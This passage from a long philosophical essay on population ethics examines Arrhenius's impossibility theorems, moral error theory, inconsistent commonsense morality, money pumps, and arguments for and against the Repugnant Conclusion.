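Moberger argues that no theorem about populations has conditions like that. His main example is Arrhenius's Third Theorem, a simpler relative of the 2011 theorem. One of its conditions is that adding people with good lives is at least as good as adding people with bad lives, which seems almost as certain as arithmetic. But total utilitarians reject another of its conditions, which in effect rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. If that condition were false, we could explain why we had believed it. We find it hard to imagine very large numbers, and we may have the wrong idea of what a life barely worth living is like.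 So Moberger thinks the theorem is more like the lottery than like arithmetic.

The conditions may also, as he says, be false but very nearly true, like Newtonian mechanics. When physicists found exceptions to Newton's theory, they didn't conclude that reasoning from observation was unreliable, or that our everyday judgments about falling objects were wrong. Similarly, an exception to one of Arrhenius's conditions would give us no reason to doubt an ordinary comparison, such as one between the population of Sweden today and its population during the Black Death.

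### Are the conditions less certain than they look?

The Third Theorem is a convenient choice for Moberger because the 2011 theorem in effect rules out only the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is much harder to accept. Moberger can reply that total utilitarians accept it too. The philosopher Simon Knutsson, by contrast, objects that most of the theorems require a satisfactory theory to let gains for happy people counterbalance somebody else's suffering. He thinks a theory should not favour such trades at all.

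So the conditions are less certain than they look. But this reply relies on the fact that thoughtful people disagree about them, and sceptics usually appeal to moral disagreement. Even if Moberger has answered the new argument, his reply may leave sceptics with the older argument from disagreement.

The comparison with Newton is also weaker than it seems. The Mere Addition Paradox needs only three judgments about particular populations. If transitivity holds, one of them is false, and none of them is a general principle that fails only in rare cases. This is also a problem for moral particularists, who think no moral principle fits every case. Moberger notes that they should expect results like Arrhenius's, but they also make judgments about particular cases, and three of those judgments conflict here.

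If its assumption about small steps holds, the 2011 theorem shows that at least one of five carefully examined convictions is false, so at most four in five are true. A lottery with five tickets is therefore a closer comparison than one with a trillion. If you say of each of the five tickets that it will lose, you are right four times out of five, which is respectable but not good enough for anything important. However, Arrhenius was looking for convictions that conflict, so his five are not a fair sample of moral convictions. His proofs don't use the conviction that it is wrong to humiliate people for fun, for example.

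A further difficulty is that, while we can check our judgments about apples by watching them fall, we seem to have no way to check a moral judgment except against other moral judgments. Moberger's reply therefore gives good reason to think that the theorems add little to the case against everyday moral judgment, but it doesn't show that such judgment is reliable.

### Could the idea of goodness contradict itself?

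Moral error theory is the view that no moral claim is true. It is more radical than scepticism, which allows that there could be moral truths nobody knows. For this reason Cowie (2022), in *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory*, tries to show that the contradiction lies in the concept of goodness, rather than resting his case on the unreliability of our judgments.

He borrows an idea from Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau, who think some moral claims are true because of the concepts they contain. One of their examples is that there is something wrong with humiliating others simply for pleasure. Anyone who understands what "wrong" means is in a position to see this, and we would be baffled by a person who denied it. Cowie thinks Arrhenius's conditions are just as good candidates. How, for example, could an equal population not be better than another of the same size in which everyone is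 worse off? His argument then runs as follows:

1. If anything is good, all five conditions are true, because they are part of the concept of goodness.
2. The five conditions can't all be true.
3. So nothing is good.

According to this argument, a good outcome is impossible in the same way that a round square is. The first premise needs its "if" because a concept can't guarantee that anything falls under it. For example, the concept of God includes benevolence, but this shows only that God is benevolent if he exists.

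One could try to escape Cowie's argument by deciding that one of the conditions isn't part of the concept of goodness. Cowie answers that we would also have to deny the condition itself, and he doubts a reasonable person could deny any of them. Another option is to replace goodness with a new concept that is consistent by stipulation. Cowie doubts this would solve the original problem, though he admits it is hard to say why it wouldn't. He also accepts that his argument may show only that nothing is good or bad, without affecting claims about right and wrong.

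The first premise is the weak point. Moberger points out that the total and average views each violate one of the five conditions, yet it would be an exaggeration to call their defenders almost crazy. We may think they are wrong about which populations are better, but they evidently know what "better" means. He also asks why we should trust a disputed theory of concepts more than our conviction that torture is bad for its victims. Cowie now seems somewhat sympathetic to this. In a footnote to a later paper, he says that his argument is perhaps better read as a refutation of Cuneo and Shafer-Landau.

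That later paper, *Why Moral Paradoxes Support Error Theory* (Cowie 2023), instead answers the most obvious objection to error theory, which is that it implies it isn't true that the Holocaust was wrong. Cowie replies that everyone who thinks there are moral truths must also accept something terrible, perhaps that we may cut up healthy people for their organs. Error theorists don't have to accept that, or that the Holocaust was permissible, because on their view nothing is permissible. Cowie claims only that error theory is not much worse off than its rivals in this respect, so its other advantages might decide the matter.

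In *An Erroneous Argument for Error Theory*, Kahn (2025) finds a logical mistake in Cowie's argument. Cowie writes as if anyone who gives up the condition about equal populations must say that a population in which everyone is better off is *never* better. But giving up the condition only means accepting at least one exception to it. Kahn also argues that error theorists don't escape the terrible verdicts. Like someone who thinks we may push a man off a bridge, an error theorist must deny that pushing him is wrong, and must also deny that the Holocaust was wrong.

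Kahn also claims that ordinary moral judgment yields no verdict on trolley problems, which seems false given the international survey of such cases. But his other objections restore most of the gap that Cowie hoped to close. If a theory troubles us because it permits killing people for their organs, we will hardly be reassured by a view that says such killing isn't wrong because nothing is wrong.

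### Attitudes instead of beliefs

Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgments are attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than beliefs. Arrhenius suggests that his theorems might give this view some support. Contradictory beliefs can't both be true, but attitudes are neither true nor false, and it is no error to want both to stay at a party and to be home early. Conflicting attitudes cause trouble when they require incompatible actions. Since we hardly ever face choices like those in the theorems, a non-cognitivist might be "justified in worrying less" about them. Shelly Kagan has similarly suggested that an inconsistent morality might be the best tool for our purposes.

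Moberger thinks this sounds like wishful thinking. It would be nice to worry less, but that is no reason to believe a theory that would allow it. We would first need independent evidence that our worry was excessive. The conflicts are also not always so remote, as climate policy shows.

Many non-cognitivists also want to keep ordinary moral reasoning, including the rule that we mustn't judge the same act both right and wrong. Cowie observes that the more closely such a view resembles realism, the more it shares realism's troubling verdicts. Someone who held a cruder version could ignore the contradictions, but would also struggle to explain what is wrong with contradicting oneself about an ordinary moral question.

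### Other puzzles in philosophy

Moberger has one more reply, which he uses against all three arguments. If they succeeded, similar arguments would succeed in much of the rest of philosophy. His main example is Peter van Inwagen's statement of the problem of free will, where free will means being able either to do something or to refrain from doing it:

1. Free will is incompatible with determinism, because we control neither the distant past nor the laws of nature, and together they would settle everything we do.
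2. Free will is incompatible with indeterminism, because adding chance to our decisions wouldn't give us control over them.
3. If free will is incompatible with both, it doesn't exist.
4. If free will doesn't exist, nobody is morally responsible for anything.
5. People are sometimes morally responsible for what they do.

Each of these claims is hard to deny, but they can't all be true. Moberger thinks they are at least as compelling as the conditions in any theorem in population ethics. Philosophers respond by looking for the false one. Harry Frankfurt, for instance, attacked the fourth claim with a counterexample, and he wasn't trying to save the subject from scepticism.

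This example doesn't suit Moberger's purpose perfectly, because the last two claims are about moral responsibility and a moral sceptic could treat the puzzle as more evidence against morality. His other examples avoid this problem. If we replace a ship's planks one at a time, our convictions about when it is still the same ship conflict, but we don't conclude that nobody can recognise a ship.

Other subjects have the same trouble, but this is only a limited comfort, because an argument may be sound even if it also discredits other things we believe. Perhaps we should be less sure of most philosophy. Moberger partly agrees. He says we usually can't be as confident in a philosophical position as in a well-established scientific theory, and denies only that philosophical intuitions are unreliable across the board.

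This modest doubt hardly matters for the ship, since sailors can do their work without settling the puzzle. But a government choosing between futures with different numbers of people has to act on some view about which is better. The theorems should make it less confident in that view, though they give it no reason to doubt that torturing prisoners is wrong.

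## Does it vindicate ordinary, inconsistent morality?

Moral theorists often complain that commonsense morality, the judgments most people make without a theory, contradicts itself. If McMahan is right that every complete and consistent theory gives an intolerable verdict somewhere, defenders of commonsense morality can fairly reply that having faults isn't a special problem for their view. A person might reasonably prefer inconsistent beliefs to a consistent theory that requires us to leave Jones in pain until the football match is over.

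Inconsistent beliefs can't all be true, but making them consistent can make them less accurate. Suppose that exactly one of five convictions is false and we have no idea which. If we keep all five, we are right about four. If we reject one at random, we have a one-in-five chance of being right about all five and a four-in-five chance of being right about only three. On average we are then right about 3.4, which is worse than keeping all five. Rejecting one improves the average only if we are more likely than not to pick the false one.

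A different defence builds on Kagan's suggestion that morality may be a tool. If we aren't describing an independent realm, he asked in a letter to Temkin that Moberger quotes, "why think that the best tools are consistent?" Temkin agreed that contradictions would be easier to accept on this view, though neither gives up moral realism because of it.

Proverbs show how inconsistent advice can be useful. "Many hands make light work" and "too many cooks spoil the broth" give opposite advice, and knowing both is better than knowing only one. But this is true only for people who can tell which proverb suits the occasion, and they can't learn that from either proverb.

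### Conflicts of duty

Some apparent contradictions in ordinary morality are only conflicts between duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* retells Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student whose brother died in the German offensive of 1940. The student thinks he ought to fight the Germans, and also that he ought to stay with his mother, who has no other consolation. He can't do both, but these beliefs don't contradict each other. To contradict the belief that he ought to stay, he would have to believe that it is *not* the case that he ought to stay.

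Rules can clash in the same way without being inconsistent. Ruth Barcan Marcus called a set of rules consistent if there is "some possible world in which they are all obeyable". A defence lawyer must keep her clients' secrets and be candid with the court. She can't do both when a client lies under oath, but she could in a world where clients never lied.

Under this definition, even "never break a promise" and "always prevent a death if you can" are consistent, since there could be a world where nobody ever had to break a promise to prevent a death. That doesn't help somebody who has to choose between them in this world. And a theory that covers every possible case can't contain both rules unless it allows the same act to be required and forbidden.

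The student's dilemma does lead to a contradiction if we assume that a person who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that nobody ought to do what they can't do. The first principle implies that the student ought to both stay and go. The second implies that this is false, because the student can't do both. Williams (1965), in *Ethical consistency*, avoids the contradiction by rejecting the first principle, known as agglomeration. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, finds this too crude. If you ought to feed the cat and ought to lock the door, then surely you ought to do both. Beirlaen would keep agglomeration for duties that a person can fulfil together.

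However, we can derive a contradiction without agglomeration. Suppose that no act is both required and forbidden, and that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it unavoidably involves. Joining the fight involves leaving his mother, so the student is both required and forbidden to leave her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that these principles are harder to deny than the other pair.

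Many philosophers therefore deny that there are any true dilemmas. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will be killed, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. These philosophers say that she has a single duty, to save one child or the other. Others think that whatever she does will be wrong. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Horta*, points out that this second view is compatible with moral realism, because on this view she has compelling reasons to save each child and neither set cancels the other.

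Dilemmas don't help much with the Mere Addition Paradox. If transitivity holds, its three judgments can't all be true in any possible world, so they fail even Marcus's generous test. Williams didn't extend his tolerance of conflict to beliefs either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he thought rationality requires us to see conflicts between beliefs as ones we can ultimately eliminate. Dilemmas fit better when the paradox is about action, and somebody must bring about one of the three populations but would be wrong to choose any of them. A defender of ordinary morality can say that people sometimes face such choices, but this gives the person choosing no guidance.

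### What decides the verdict?

Inconsistent principles don't free us from monstrous verdicts, because they imply those verdicts as well as their denials. Suppose someone accepts transitivity and thinks that A+ is at least as good as A and that Z is better than A+. Her beliefs imply the Repugnant Conclusion that Z is better than A, just as a total utilitarian's do, even if she also insists that Z is worse. This conclusion is harmless only as long as something stops her from acting on it.

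Joe Carlsmith discusses an everyday example in an online essay about why people who don't believe in objective moral truths should bother to make their values systematic. Most of us are inclined to believe three things:

1. It is wrong to let a nearby child drown to avoid ruining an expensive suit.
2. It is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
3. There is no morally significant difference between the two cases.

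A person can believe all three, but has to either buy the suit or not, however relaxed they are about consistency. Carlsmith therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat consistency as just one value among others, which we might care about only a little.

So something outside the three claims decides how we spend the money. It may be good judgment, but it may also be our desire for the suit or the order in which we thought about the cases, since the order of examples affects even philosophers' judgments. Suppose we listed what a defender of ordinary morality would do in every possible case. The list wouldn't contradict itself, because she can't both do something and not do it. If McMahan is right, the list must either contain something intolerable or be incoherent in some other way, for instance because she would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

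Moral particularists, such as Jonathan Dancy, let judgment decide, because they think what matters morally depends thoroughly on context. Fun usually counts in an act's favour, for example, but a bully's enjoyment of cruelty seems to make the cruelty worse. Particularists can easily reject the third claim about the suit, since no two cases are exactly alike. But a particularist's verdicts may be consistent, so this doesn't defend inconsistency. Particularism also makes it too easy to keep a convenient verdict, since anyone accused of treating like cases differently can reply that the cases aren't alike.

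### Paying to go in a circle

It is possible to choose in a circle, taking A+ over A, Z over A+, and A over Z, although someone who does so must still do something when all three are available. In a review of Temkin's *Rethinking the Good*, Kraut suggests that such a circle might even be reasonable. In a league of three baseball teams, the Bears might always beat the Lions because they have better pitching, the Lions always beat the Wolves because they have better batting, and the Wolves always beat the Bears because they have a better strategy. There is some reason to call each winner the better of the two teams, because a different strength matters in each match. But Kraut doesn't think the Bears and the Lions could each be better than the other, since the standard can't change within a single comparison.

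The usual objection to such preferences is that other people can exploit them. Suppose a trustee has $10 million and a plan for a settlement that will lead to population A. A contractor offers to change the plan for $1 million each time, and she thinks each change is worth the fee:

| Trade | Her reason | Plan afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | A | $10 million |
| 1 | Everyone in A gains, and the added lives are worth living | A+ | $9 million |
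| 2 | The same people are better off on the whole, and equal | Z | $8 million |
| 3 | Excellent lives are better than drab ones | A | $7 million |

She now has the plan she started with and $3 million less. If the offers continue, she will run out of money after the tenth trade and be left with A+, which she thinks is worse than Z.

She could avoid this by looking ahead, choosing one of the three plans and sticking to it. According to Carlsmith, Gustafsson argues in a book on money pumps that it is irrational to keep a commitment when one's later preferences go against it. Carlsmith isn't convinced, and people often keep such commitments. But looking ahead works only if she knows what the contractor will offer. Otherwise, she may behave like a diner who chooses chocolate ice cream over vanilla, hears that there is also strawberry, then pays to switch to vanilla.

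Going in a circle may not always be a mistake. Carlsmith imagines a person who would rather have a moderately happy child than no child. She would rather have no child than pay for a very expensive operation that would make the child very happy, but if she has a child and the operation is available, she must pay for it. Believing the operation doesn't exist, she pays to become pregnant. She then learns that it does and pays for it too. Finally, she finds out that she isn't pregnant yet and pays to avoid becoming pregnant. She ends up where she began, with less money, but no single step seems foolish.

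A defender of transitivity can answer that having a child without the operation is a different outcome once the operation is available, because it then involves neglecting a duty. That is plausible here, but if we may redescribe outcomes whenever a circular ranking looks reasonable, transitivity no longer rules anything out.

Carlsmith's best point is that the trustee can get out of the circle only by giving up one of three moral convictions, and saving a few dollars is a poor reason to do that. But suppose that, instead of the trustee paying a fee, one construction worker dies each time the plan changes, and the trustee thinks the improvement for thousands of people is worth one life. After three changes, three people are dead and the plan is the same as before. That is surely intolerable, and it results from trying to keep every conviction.

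Cyclic preferences cause trouble even without a series of trades. Suppose you prefer apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One lottery gives you an even chance of apples or pears, and another gives you an even chance of oranges or grapes. Since you prefer apples to oranges and pears to grapes, the first lottery seems better. But you also prefer grapes to apples and oranges to pears, so the second seems better. To avoid the contradiction, you have to reject the principle that one lottery is better than another if we can match each of its prizes with an equally likely but worse prize in the other.

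*On Larry Temkin's Rethinking the Good* (2015) asks whether all moral reasoning would come to a halt if transitivity failed. That seems exaggerated, because many of our comparisons aren't part of any circular ranking. Temkin agrees that giving up transitivity wouldn't tell us what to do in the hard cases, but replies that a philosopher seeks the truth, which may be disappointing. A realist can fairly reply this way, but someone who defends inconsistency because it makes morality a better tool can't, since a tool that fails whenever we face a hard choice isn't a very good one.

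### Trusting judgment only in familiar cases

Perhaps we should rely on ordinary moral judgment in familiar cases and decline to judge elsewhere. The blogger Scott Alexander took roughly this view in his review of *What We Owe the Future* by the philosopher William MacAskill. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Alexander says he would keep a world of five billion extremely happy people whatever the arguments. If every set of axioms led to terrible conclusions at the extremes, he would "just refuse to extend things to infinity". He later admitted that he had been doing philosophy like everyone else.

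There is a reasonable case for this. Our moral reactions developed in small groups that dealt with everyday problems, so we have little reason to expect them to agree about trillions of lives. Some people go further and say that morality has no definite answer in such remote cases, a view they call moral indefinability. There may be no fact about whether a houseboat is a building until we decide how to use the word, and whether Z is better than A may be similar.

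Limiting our principles in this way can also remove contradictions between them. Temkin makes this point about his chain of pains, where the principle we use for pains of similar intensity doesn't apply to comparing torture with mosquito bites. If we also refuse to apply transitivity across the whole chain, no contradiction remains. But our morality is then a consistent one that gives up either completeness or transitivity, which McMahan's claim already allows.

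The fallback also leaves a good deal unsettled. Our convictions conflict even about familiar choices, such as buying a suit or deciding, as a lawyer, what to do about a client's lie. And a government choosing an energy policy can't suspend judgment, since even doing nothing affects who is born.

A worse problem is that somebody has to decide which cases count as familiar. Carlsmith observes that slaveholders could have said in their defense that they went with their gut. Slavery was as familiar to them as to the people they enslaved, who judged it differently, so we can't use familiarity to decide whose judgment to trust. In practice, powerful people would probably decide which questions were too obvious or too strange to discuss. They would also find it easier to ignore criticism. A reformer can point out that a slaveholder condemns in other people what he does himself, but this has no force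 if the slaveholder may reply that a good morality needn't be consistent.

A better test than familiarity might be whether a judgment has stood up to objections from the people it affects. The slaveholders' judgment would have failed this test, while the judgment that torturing prisoners is wrong passes easily. But we can't use the test for judgments about future populations, because those people don't exist yet and can't object. We also can't use it for the very familiar judgment that eating farm animals is acceptable, because the animals can't object either.

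## Should we accept the least bad theory?

Ordinary judgment can't tell us which future population is best, so perhaps we should choose a consistent theory and accept its worst implication. We could choose by using the other conditions in a theorem as an argument against the least credible one. Moberger thinks the best condition to reject in Arrhenius's Third Theorem is the one that in effect rules out the Repugnant Conclusion.

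Someone who is certain that the Repugnant Conclusion is false can use that as a premise for rejecting one of the other conditions. If all five conditions are equally credible, such arguments give no more reason to reject one than another.

Moberger adds that a condition can be less credible than each of the others and still be more credible than the others taken together. Suppose we initially think the weakest condition is 70 per cent likely to be true and each of the other four is 90 per cent likely, independently of the rest. The chance that all four are true is then about 66 per cent. If we learn that exactly one of the five is false, the chance that it is the weakest is about 49 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for each of the others. Rejecting the weakest is the best single guess, but it is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If we had been 95 per cent sure of each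 of the other four, the chance that the weakest was the false one would be about 67 per cent. So rejecting the weakest condition works only if it is much less credible than each of the rest.

### The case for the Repugnant Conclusion

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that denying the Repugnant Conclusion is much less credible than the claims that denial conflicts with. He uses the version of the paradox in which everyone in A is better off in A+. To show that A+ is better than A, he appeals to the Modal Pareto Principle, which holds that one outcome is better than another if everybody who would exist in either would rationally prefer it out of self-interest. The original people would prefer A+ because they gain a unit of welfare, and the added people would prefer it because a life slightly worth living is better for them than no life at all. Z could then be worse than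 A+ only if equality were bad in itself, which almost nobody believes.

Huemer grants that we may sometimes reject an argument without finding the mistake in it. We know that things move, even if we can't say what is wrong with Zeno's arguments that motion is impossible. To help decide when an intuition should give way instead, he asks five questions:

1. Does it conflict with other firm and widely shared intuitions?
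2. Could a bias or mistake explain why we have it?
3. Do several independent arguments count against it?
4. Does it lack support from other intuitions or from a satisfactory theory?
5. Does the opposite view have a natural explanation?

Each yes answer is a reason to revise the intuition, though none is decisive. Huemer thinks five of the answers are yes for the intuition that A is better than Z.

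He suggests several biases that might explain it. We may imagine living in each world and prefer A, ignoring everyone who would never live if A came about. We also can't picture large numbers, so a billion years of pleasure sounds hardly better than a million. And we are bad at compounding small quantities. If you could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. Finally, it is hard to tell a life barely worth living from one slightly worse than nothing, so we may picture Z as full of bad lives.

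Huemer also thinks we are biased towards people who already exist. Suppose a couple are considering a third child, who would have a good life but leave them slightly worse off. A friend who says it would be better not to have the child sounds reasonable. Twenty years later, their daughter Sally is enjoying her life, and the friend says at dinner that it would have been better if she had never been born. This is outrageous, although it is the same claim in the past tense. The friend's bad manners surely explain some of the outrage, but the remark would sound wrong even if Sally weren't there.

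These are good reasons to be less confident that A is better than Z, but they don't remove the intuition entirely. Many people would still prefer 100 excellent lives to 10,000 drab ones, and those numbers are small enough to picture. Also, if we can't grasp how good a trillion slightly good lives would be, we can't grasp how bad a million lives of torment would be either.

This matters because Huemer accepts the total view, not just the Repugnant Conclusion. He argues that every rival has an even worse implication. One rival is based on Jan Narveson's idea that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Suppose we could make everyone alive slightly happier by creating ten billion people in constant agony. On this view, doing so would be an improvement, because the new people wouldn't otherwise have existed and so are not worse off. That seems worse than the Repugnant Conclusion.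 But the total view also implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion, so we should compare that with the worst implications of rival views. The total view's advantage is then much less clear.

### Whales and ordinary lives

In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö (2020) defends the conclusion with a similar argument and adds another reason to distrust the intuition against it. He argues that if the conclusion itself were repugnant, every example of it should seem repugnant, and some don't.

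Suppose ten billion people live wonderfully for a while, use up the earth's resources, and are the last sentient beings there. Alternatively, people could conserve resources and live poorer lives, still worth living, for millions of years. The short, happy future is no longer obviously better. Or suppose that A contains ten billion blue whales, which live for eighty contented years, eating krill and never going hungry or worrying. The people in Z have lives like ours, asleep for a third of the time, anxious or grieving for another third, and quite happy for the rest. Tännsjö, who thinks only happiness matters, suggests that such a life might contain barely more happiness than unhappiness.

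He thinks Parfit's muzak-and-potatoes version repels people because the best things in life are lost, and that this loss has nothing to do with numbers. Parfit later agreed in part, writing that if everyone in Z had one of the best experiences once in their life, it would be "less repugnant" to think Z better than A.

This shows that the conclusion isn't repugnant in every case, but a defender of the total view has to accept it in every case. The total view also ranks the muzak-and-potatoes version of Z above a world full of friendship and music, and that is the version most people reject. Tännsjö grants that a single false instance would make the Repugnant Conclusion false. He also accepts that when the intuition against Z fades, no intuition in favour of Z replaces it, so the case for Z has to rest on the arguments.

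### What people outside philosophy think

If these intuitions belong mainly to philosophers, we may have less reason to trust them. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues tested them in nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. Three examined how people weigh happiness against suffering in a population, two examined whether people think it is good or bad to create new people, and four examined whether people care about total or average welfare.

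*Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, describes research in which participants thought a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall. It reports that people would press a button to create a new world only if it had, on average, about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. The Center is an advocacy group with an interest in that result, but the figure suggests that most people would find the Very Repugnant Conclusion hard to accept.

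Other results help Huemer. Participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, whereas many philosophers consider creating happy people neutral. Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier survey about a couple deciding whether to have a child. Nearly 75 per cent of respondents thought that the child's possible happiness and possible suffering both mattered morally, while 15 per cent thought that only the suffering did. If creating happy people is good, it is harder to deny that A+ is better than A.

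The participants cared about both total and average welfare. They even judged it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average, an implication that philosophers usually treat as nearly refuting the average view. Participants preferred the higher total more strongly when the researchers prompted them to reflect. This is some evidence that concern for the average is partly a quick reaction that fades with thought.

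Relying heavily on these findings would be rash. The Unjournal commissioned two expert evaluations of the paper. David Reinstein, who summarised them, calls the paper a strong start that needs further work, and one evaluator raised concerns that might make any such survey less meaningful. Most people have never compared whole populations before, and it is unclear how much we can learn from their first answers about which conviction is weakest.

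### Does every ranking have a repugnant conclusion?

*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021), a joint declaration by 29 philosophers, economists and others, makes three modest claims. The first is that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. The second is that we should not doubt that ethics exists or is coherent just because many plausible principles imply that conclusion. The third is that other properties of a theory also matter and may prove decisive.

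"What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?" claims only that a moral theory doesn't have to avoid the conclusion. It doesn't say that the conclusion is true, endorse the total view, or say whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable. Its signatories have different reasons. Some distrust the intuition that the conclusion is unacceptable, as Huemer does, or read the theorems as arguments for the conclusion. Others think it will never affect a real choice, or doubt that "a life worth living" is well enough defined for the question to make sense. So the declaration gives little support to any one theory, and having 29 signatories doesn't strengthen its arguments.

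It ends by quoting a late remark of Parfit's: "We cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible." This goes too far, as Huemer's example of Zeno shows. Whether we can justifiably reject an argument this way depends on how implausible the conclusion is and how strong the argument is.

Spears and Budolfson, two of the signatories, make a bolder argument in *Repugnant conclusions* (2021). They point out that economists usually define the Repugnant Conclusion by comparing two populations with no members in common, but every real choice leaves some people unaffected, such as everyone who has already died. If it is repugnant to create a multitude of drab lives instead of a few excellent ones, it should be just as repugnant when there are also people the choice doesn't affect. Once the definition includes such cases, the average view has repugnant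 implications too, as the example of the aliens showed.

Spears and Budolfson prove that a very large class of rankings has such implications. They also observe that similar trade-offs arise when nobody is added. Suppose the welfare of ten people falls from 100 to -100, while 300,000 others each gain a hundredth of a unit. The losses come to 2,000 and the gains to 3,000, so the total, average and critical-level views all count this as an improvement. Spears and Budolfson conclude that avoiding repugnance shouldn't be a goal, since no plausible ranking can avoid it altogether.

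The proofs assume that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous (roughly, tiny changes in welfare never cause sudden jumps in value). So they do not apply to people who decline to compare some populations, or to Carlson's ranking, which puts higher goods first. Even if every ranking has repugnant instances, some may have fewer or milder ones. Someone with McMahan's sympathies could also accept the proofs and draw the opposite conclusion, that if all these rankings are repugnant, perhaps none is tolerable.

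### Puzzles for everyone

Chappell makes a similar point about utilitarianism. He argues that many of the puzzles people hold against it arise for everyone, because anyone who cares about outcomes at all has to compare future populations and decide what to do about tiny probabilities and infinite numbers.

This is right but incomplete, because people who face the same question can give different answers. A total utilitarian is committed to the Very Repugnant Conclusion and to preferring a tiny chance of a vast benefit over a certain but much smaller one. A deontologist can look for a more acceptable answer to each puzzle, and may accept an untidy theory to get one.

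Utilitarianism also has problems of its own. It implies that the surgeon should take the young man's organs if nobody will find out and nothing else goes wrong, and that we should feed the utility monster. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, call some of its counterintuitive implications "very practical", so defenders can't dismiss them all as science fiction. Deontologists have to answer the cases of Mary's dials and the people in suitcases, which cause utilitarians no difficulty. Chappell's point therefore removes the shared puzzles from the comparison, but it doesn't show that utilitarianism does better on the rest.

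### The same method in other hands

A critical-level theorist can agree with Huemer that we should reject the weakest condition but disagree about which condition is weakest. She keeps transitivity and the judgment that Z is better than A+, adds the premise that A is better than Z, and concludes that A+ is worse than A. Her argument is as valid as his. According to Zuber and colleagues, someone could reach her view without considering the Repugnant Conclusion, by holding that unaffected people shouldn't influence a choice and that adding barely good lives makes things worse in populations of realistic size.

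In exchange, she has to accept what Huemer calls the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, that any world of torment is better than a large enough world of barely good lives. Huemer says that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson embrace this conclusion, which he finds amazing. But they may well be just as amazed that he thinks enough barely good lives can compensate for any amount of torment.

Defenders of the average view give up the condition that adding people with good lives is never worse than adding people with bad ones. They can cite Caviola's participants, who cared about the average even when everyone was suffering. But those participants also thought it good to create happy people, and on the average view it often isn't. Parfit objected that the average view makes research into ancient Egypt relevant to whether we should have children, because the happier the Egyptians were, the happier our children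 must be to raise the average.

Huemer shows that giving the average only a little weight doesn't help. If 1,000 people each have a welfare of 100, we can add either one person at -1 or a million people who share a single unit of welfare between them. The totals are nearly equal, at 99,999 and 100,001, but the averages are about 99.9 and 0.1. So even if a unit of average welfare counts for only a twentieth as much as a unit of total welfare, adding the unhappy person is better. If the average has even less weight, a larger example of the same kind gives the same result.

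A deontologist can start from the premise that killing the young man is wrong and reject whichever abstract principle conflicts with it. In the suitcase cases, this might be the principle that we should do whatever improves everyone's prospects. The conviction about the surgeon doesn't do very well on Huemer's five tests. It conflicts with attractive principles about what is good for everybody, and several arguments count against it. Some psychologists explain it as an emotional reaction, and consequentialism gives a simple explanation of the opposite view. It does well only on the fourth test, because it fits many other convictions about consent and people's rights over their own bodies.

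Yet hardly anyone would give up the intuition, and most people are probably more confident in it than in any principle about prospects. A deontologist can fairly object that Huemer's questions leave out how confident we are in the intuition after considering the arguments. If we include that confidence, we have to rely on the disputed convictions to decide which condition is weakest.

### What would make a theory least bad?

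Counting bad implications may not identify the least bad theory, because a theory can have fewer of them simply by covering fewer cases. Ionescu suggests that theories may differ in "incoherence density", and compares consequentialism to a powerful mathematical system that can express more than a weaker one but leaves more questions undecidable. The comparison is loose, but it illustrates the problem with counting.

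The count also depends on how we define the implications. On the usual definitions, the total view implies two of the Repugnant, Very Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions, and the average view implies only one. If we follow Spears and Budolfson and allow unaffected people in the background, the average view implies all three and the total view still implies two, so the total view now has the lower count.

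We could instead ask how terrible each theory's worst verdict is. This is closer to what McMahan meant by calling some verdicts intolerable, and it stops us from treating a minor oddity as equal to a massacre. But people disagree about which verdicts are worst. Tännsjö complains that names such as "repugnant" and "sadistic" are slurs. Someone who learned the arguments under neutral names might rank the conclusions differently.

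We could also ask how remote the bad cases are. The Repugnant Conclusion allows populations of unlimited size, and some of the 29 signatories think that theories which imply it may agree with their rivals in every feasible choice. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* considers whether, given the facts about climate change, all the rival rankings might favour the same policy. If so, a government could use the total view to choose its climate policy without acting on that view's worst implication.

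These measures can disagree. Carlson's view, which puts higher goods first, meets all five conditions of the 2011 theorem, while the total view violates one. But Carlson's view does badly with small risks. Every football match brings a small risk that a spectator will die on the way there. If watching football is only a mild pleasure, Carlson's view implies that the match should never take place, however many people would enjoy it.

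| Measure | Total view | Higher goods first | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions violated | One | None | Higher goods first |
| Gravity of the verdict | Creating people in torment can be part of an improvement | Millions miss a mild pleasure to avoid a tiny risk to one person | Higher goods first |
| Remoteness of the case | A choice between whole populations that nobody is likely to face | Any weekend | Total view |

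One could dispute the middle row by choosing a harsher example, such as relief from years of boredom and poverty, but the other two rows would still conflict.

The measure we should use depends on why we want a theory. An official who has to apply one to ordinary decisions has good reason to prefer a theory whose monstrous implications arise only in remote cases. Remoteness matters much less if we want to know which theory is true, because a false verdict about an imaginary population refutes a theory as thoroughly as a false verdict about a real one. Remoteness may still matter indirectly, since our judgments about strange cases are less reliable, but then we should also be less sure that the theory's verdicts in those cases are monstrous.

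## Does holding several values or theories at once help?

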